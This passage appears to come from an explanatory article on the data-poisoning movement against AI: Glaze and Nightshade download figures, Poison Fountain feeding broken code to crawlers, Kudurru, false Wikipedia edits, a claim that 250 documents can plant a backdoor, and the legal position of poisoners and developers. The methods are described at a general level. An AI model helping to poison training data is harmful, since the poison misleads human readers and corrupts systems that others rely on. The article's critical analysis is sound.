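Download figures show wide interest, mostly in Glaze. Zhao told AFP that people had downloaded Glaze more than 1.6 million times, and later told the University of Chicago Magazine that the total had reached five million in 21 months. The magazine's latest count was almost seven million. *Empoisonner les données d'une IA est-il un crime* reports nearly nine million downloads for Glaze and Nightshade together.

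Figures for Nightshade alone are older and less precise. Users downloaded it 250,000 times in its first five days, and Zhao later told Scientific American only that downloads were in the hundreds of thousands. The number of altered images online would be a better measure of the risk to developers than downloads, but no public count seems to exist.

Nightshade is now part of a wider movement to corrupt AI training data, much of it aimed at text and code. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes people who hope enough misleading material will make future systems too unreliable to use. AI Minor News Flash (2026), a brief news digest and not a strong source, reports that website operators are sending junk to crawlers that ignore robots.txt, the file that states what automated visitors may collect. It names one project, Poison Fountain, which supplies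 code that looks correct but doesn't run.

A similar method already existed for images. Kudurru, a program from the startup Spawning, lets websites block suspected scrapers or send them pictures that don't match what they requested. More than a thousand sites had joined its network by the time of the AFP report.

These methods mostly affect software that takes material without permission, so they stay fairly close to Nightshade's stated purpose. False information on public pages also reaches human readers. SoylentNews' *In the face of rampant AI, is 'data poisoning' a new form*, which excerpts an April 2026 essay from The Conversation, lists websites with invented facts, Reddit jokes and Wikipedia edits among the ways to poison data. False Wikipedia edits would harm the site's readers and volunteer editors, who don't control the companies being protested.

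The essay suggests that poisoning may be a form of civil disobedience and compares it to Rosa Parks's refusal to give up her bus seat. But Parks acted in public, while unlabelled poison works only if nobody notices it. The essay's other comparison, to workers who put salt in sugar bowls or broke farm machinery, fits better. The essay also exaggerates how easy the protest is. Its claim that 250 poisoned documents could compromise models of any size is based on tests of a backdoor, not of general damage.

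TechRadar's main criticism is that poisoning may damage the wrong systems. Companies that run large commercial models filter their data heavily, while AI systems in hospitals, banks and government agencies often rely on narrower datasets with fewer checks. A narrow dataset does contain fewer clean examples to outweigh the poison. But a hospital's own scans don't come from the open web, so a protester who posts altered images is unlikely to poison them. A system trained on public pictures of a specialised subject, such as plant diseases, would be more exposed.

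### The legal position

The clearest legal duties fall on developers. According to the essay excerpted by SoylentNews, the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act requires appropriate measures to prevent and detect data poisoning. This duty, in Article 15, applies to high-risk systems once the Act's rules for them take effect. The Act classifies systems as high-risk largely by use, such as in hiring or medical devices, so an ordinary image generator would rarely qualify. Article 15 doesn't settle whether a person who supplies poison is liable.

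The essay says that individuals might face criminal penalties under US or UK computer misuse laws, and that interfering with a model would probably breach an AI company's terms of service. *Poisoning your enemies is generally frowned upon*, a post on the marketing blog of the software company HubSpot, points out that there is no direct precedent.

Legal liability would depend largely on the facts. An artist who posts an altered picture on her own website doesn't break into a developer's computers, because the developer's software copies the picture from her site. She may also never have agreed to the developer's terms of service, which normally bind only people who have. Someone who took over lapsed domains to send false images to users of a known dataset would find it harder to claim they were protecting their own work.

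Intent could matter in either case. A developer's lawyers would probably quote the Nightshade guide, which calls the tool "a poison attack", while the artist's lawyers could cite the tool's stated aim of encouraging licensing.

A developer who sued would also have to connect the damage to particular images. That would be technically difficult, and the developer would have to show that it had copied those images for training, which could help the artist bring a copyright claim. A saboteur with no artwork to protect would be just as hard to trace.
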